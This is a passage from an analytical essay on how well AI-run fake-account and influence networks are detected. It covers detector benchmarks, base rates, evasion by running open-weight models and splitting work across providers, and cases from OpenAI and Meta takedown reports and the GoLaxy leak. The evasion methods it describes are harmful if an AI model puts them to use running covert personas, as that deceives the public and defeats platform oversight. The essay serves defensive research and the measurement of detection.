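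Account age may also become less useful for detecting fake accounts. Most of the fox8 bots used accounts more than seven years old. In a fraud investigation, Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to be held until they were old enough to look established.

The best results on AI-run accounts come from a 2026 paper by Wang, Lin and colleagues. *TRACE-Bot* compared its own detector with 11 others, and tested the detectors on the fox8 bots and on bots from a simulated social network. Half of the accounts in each test were human, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows some of the results.

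| Detector | What it relies on | Correct on fox8 | Correct on simulated bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Bot | Profile, activity and text | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| CACL | Links between accounts | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| BotMoE | Profile, text and links | 93.2% | 66.3% |
| LMBot | A language model with information on links | 89.7% | 48.5% |
| BotRuler | Fixed rules, such as how often an account posts | 54.2% | 50.0% |

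Several older detectors were close to useless on the simulated bots, but two still caught nearly all of them. AI-run accounts can therefore be detected in principle, though a platform still using an older detector might miss most of them.

An accuracy of 98.5% is also less impressive on a real platform, where bots are much rarer than in the test. On the fox8 test set of 228 bots and 228 people, TRACE-Bot's published rates amount to missing three bots and wrongly flagging four people. Suppose a platform applied it to 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 were AI-run. At the same rates, it would find about 987 of the bots but also flag about 1,700 real people, so nearly two thirds of the flagged accounts would be genuine. If only 100 accounts were AI-run, about 95% of the flagged accounts would be genuine. A platform would therefore need other evidence before banning anyone, such as signs that many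 accounts share an operator.

The tests may also be too easy. Yang and Menczer took their human accounts from collections made years before ChatGPT, while the bots dated from 2023, so a detector could succeed partly by detecting the age of the data. Consistent with this, TRACE-Bot did just as well on fox8 when Wang and colleagues gave it only profile information and no posts. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that many tests exaggerate performance because researchers pick the human accounts at random. It recommends comparing bots with real people who post as often, and warns that detectors often fail as bots' personas change.

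Platforms have data that outside researchers lack, such as the devices and connections behind each account, so they can probably detect covert networks better. But they don't publish error rates for this detection. As evidence that behavioural detection still works, Meta cites its use of behavioural and technical signals to identify the networks it removed. Meta could report the same removals even if those methods missed half of all networks, because the networks it missed would not be in the report.

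Two of Meta's cases suggest that some networks with advanced AI personas stay up until an outsider points them out. Meta found the Burke Institute network after OpenAI shared information about it, and its investigation of a network run by the Pakistani military's public relations wing also began with a tip from another company. The Pakistani operators had used AI to choose targets, write in English and Urdu, and create realistic video "journalists", and about 64,000 accounts followed their Facebook Pages. These are two of the most AI-intensive networks Meta has disclosed. Meta might have found them later on its own, and two cases can't establish a pattern.

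AI has made text a poor clue for detecting influence networks, but coordination and account data still expose many of them. AI may therefore help networks survive takedowns, but no published data show how much.

### The operations nobody catches

If investigators mostly catch clumsy operators, the public record will be full of failures however well the others are doing.

AI companies can see what their customers ask for, but cannot track the answer once somebody copies it. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI matched comments written by one ChatGPT user to posts by various X and Telegram accounts, but could not establish how the text reached those accounts. Operators also divide their work among several companies' models. Meta points out that each developer then sees only part of the operation, which may look like ordinary office work, and that the harm may be easier to recognise on the platform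 where the parts are combined.

When an operator runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer sees any of the operation. OpenAI's February 2026 report contains the clearest example. The company banned a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who had been editing status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". These status reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms, and more than 100 tactics for silencing critics at home and abroad. They also mentioned locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

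In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. None of the campaign's posts that OpenAI found online seemed to come from its models. If the user had written the reports without ChatGPT, OpenAI might never have known about the campaign. The refusal seems to have made little difference, since the staff had other tools.

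Leaked papers from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe another system that Western AI companies would have had little chance of seeing. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson released the papers through Vanderbilt University in *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to a summary by Lawfare, the papers describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of pieces of data a day, builds psychological profiles and creates personas. SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* reports that GoLaxy used DeepSeek. The company had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025).

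It is less clear what the system actually did. The Record reports that the 399 pages describe work already under way in Hong Kong, Taiwan and possibly the United States. GoLaxy denies having built a bot network or worked on any election. The AI Incident Database notes that the source was apparently an employee angry about pay and conditions, and that most of the papers are undated and the rest are mainly from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The 2020 papers predate ChatGPT, so they can't describe a system built on today's models. A contractor also has reason to exaggerate to its clients, as the sellers of the Malaysian platform did. The papers are good evidence that the company wanted to build AI personas on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that the personas persuaded anyone.

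Leaks and careless paperwork are also valuable because they reveal operations through something other than their posts, so they are less likely to favor operations that post badly. The campaign against Takaichi is the best example. OpenAI learned of it from a status report and only then searched for its posts, using the hashtag named in the report. If AI companies and platforms were mostly missing the successful operations, one found this way would have had a fair chance of being successful, but this one was not. Its most popular YouTube video had four views, its posts on X typically had no engagement, and its most viewed image on the art site Pixiv had been seen 108 times.

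This is one campaign, and OpenAI thinks it found only part of it. The operators reported that platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days. Other reports by the same user described direct pressure on dissidents, including a false rumour that one had died, supported by a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Such harassment can seriously harm one person without attracting an audience.

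### Could a success stay hidden?

The best reply to the worry about hidden successes is that an operation that reaches many people must leave traces. Its posts collect views, people share them, journalists write about them and somebody eventually asks who is behind the account. Operators can hide the writing by using open-weight models, but their accounts still have to appear on a platform and act together there.

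Outsiders do find operations this way. Voice of America reported on the fake obituary in October 2023, more than two years before OpenAI connected it to the "cyber special operations". The think tank GLOBSEC was the first to draw attention to a fictitious research institute that a Russian network used for opinion polls in Moldova, and Meta later removed the network. The French government agency VIGINUM helped Meta counter a Russian-backed network in Africa.

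The African network also shows how large an operation can grow before a platform removes it. It worked through local freelancers, and about 621,400 accounts followed its Facebook Pages by the time Meta took them down. Discovery may also come too late to matter for a vote. Twitter published its list of Internet Research Agency accounts only after the 2016 election.

Investigators can see that an account has a large audience, but the audience alone doesn't show that the account is fake. If a fake persona presented as a local nurse gains 50,000 followers, the account will look like that of a popular nurse, and investigators would need some other reason to suspect it. They also have less evidence than before, since X no longer releases archives of posts. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* describes the available evidence on AI in the American general election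 as "glimpses", partly from an archive that relied on people submitting examples.

A network of agents that changed the views of millions of people in a national election would probably have come to light by now, through its audience, a leak or a careless employee. A dozen personas in a town's Facebook groups, or an agent that talks to people in private messages, might have gone unnoticed. The persuasion experiments and the labour argument suggest that agents would be most useful in these settings. The lack of documented effects is therefore fairly good evidence against a large hidden effect on national opinion, but almost no evidence about small, local or private effects.

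### Who is reporting, and why

Most of this information comes from companies with an interest in what it shows. Meta wants users, advertisers and regulators to believe it has its platforms under control, and it also develops AI models. Clegg's statement about incremental gains served both interests, and the same article compared Meta's safeguards favourably with those of other platforms. OpenAI has an interest in reporting that its model refused. It also has an interest in the conclusion it published in February 2026, that AI content was not the decisive factor in how far posts spread.

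Some companies have an incentive to raise concern rather than reassure. A company that sells access to closed models may benefit when attention turns to open-weight ones. Firms that detect fake accounts sell more when people are worried, and contractors such as GoLaxy want clients to think their systems are powerful.

The reports may still be accurate, and outsiders can check some of their claims. Meta publishes the web domains and other technical traces of the networks it removes, and anyone could look up the view counts on the Takaichi videos while they were online. The most credible statements are those awkward for the company making them, such as OpenAI's disclosure that a ChatGPT user's operation had reached a European politician, or Meta's acknowledgement that what it can see on its own services limits its efforts. General claims that defences still work deserve less weight, because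 only the company has the data to test them.

### Records that would narrow the gap

The most useful step would be to match an AI company's records of which text its model wrote, and when, with a platform's records of how many real people saw that text and how long the account that posted it survived.

The takedown records on the Burke Institute come close to supporting an estimate of uplift. OpenAI described what the operators asked ChatGPT to write, and Meta described the accounts. Meta reported that the operators spent $6,400 on advertisements and ended up with about 400 followers on Facebook and Instagram, or about $16 per follower. An estimate of uplift would also require knowing which posts came from ChatGPT and how they performed compared with the rest, and neither company published that information.

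OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user connected to Rybar, a Russian media network with a large following, who had ChatGPT write seven posts from one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. One, on an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, on an account with 827 followers, had 57. Since the same model wrote both posts in the same batch, the difference in views most likely came from the accounts.

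This comparison covers different accounts using the same model. To measure what AI adds, researchers would have to compare AI-written with human-written posts on the same account, ideally from before and after the operators adopted a model. To measure what autonomy adds, they would compare periods when a person chose the account's actions with periods when an agent did. They would also need to know how each network was discovered, so that they could analyse networks found through tips and leaks separately from those the platform's own software caught.

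Meta already gives approved researchers access to previously public posts from networks it has removed, and it exchanges leads with OpenAI. A trusted third party could match the two companies' records without either company handing over private conversations. Meta's archive would be much more useful if it also included view counts for real users, removal dates and labels for model-written posts.

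Researchers could also estimate how many accounts everyone has missed. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Suppose a platform finds 200 fake accounts in a debate and an independent team finds 100, of which 50 are also on the platform's list. The platform found half of the team's accounts, so it probably found about half of all the fake accounts, which suggests a total of around 400. The estimate is too low if both groups rely on the same clues, because they will miss the same accounts. The method works best when one group starts from evidence unrelated to the posts, such as an AI company's records or a leak.

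For operations that run on open-weight models, investigators would have to get the agents' logs from a leak, a defector or a police seizure. Without those logs, platforms would hold the only systematic evidence, and they could make it more useful by testing their own detection. A platform could have a separate team run harmless AI accounts on its service, then publish what share its investigators found and how quickly. This would provide an estimate of s instead of a general assurance about detection.
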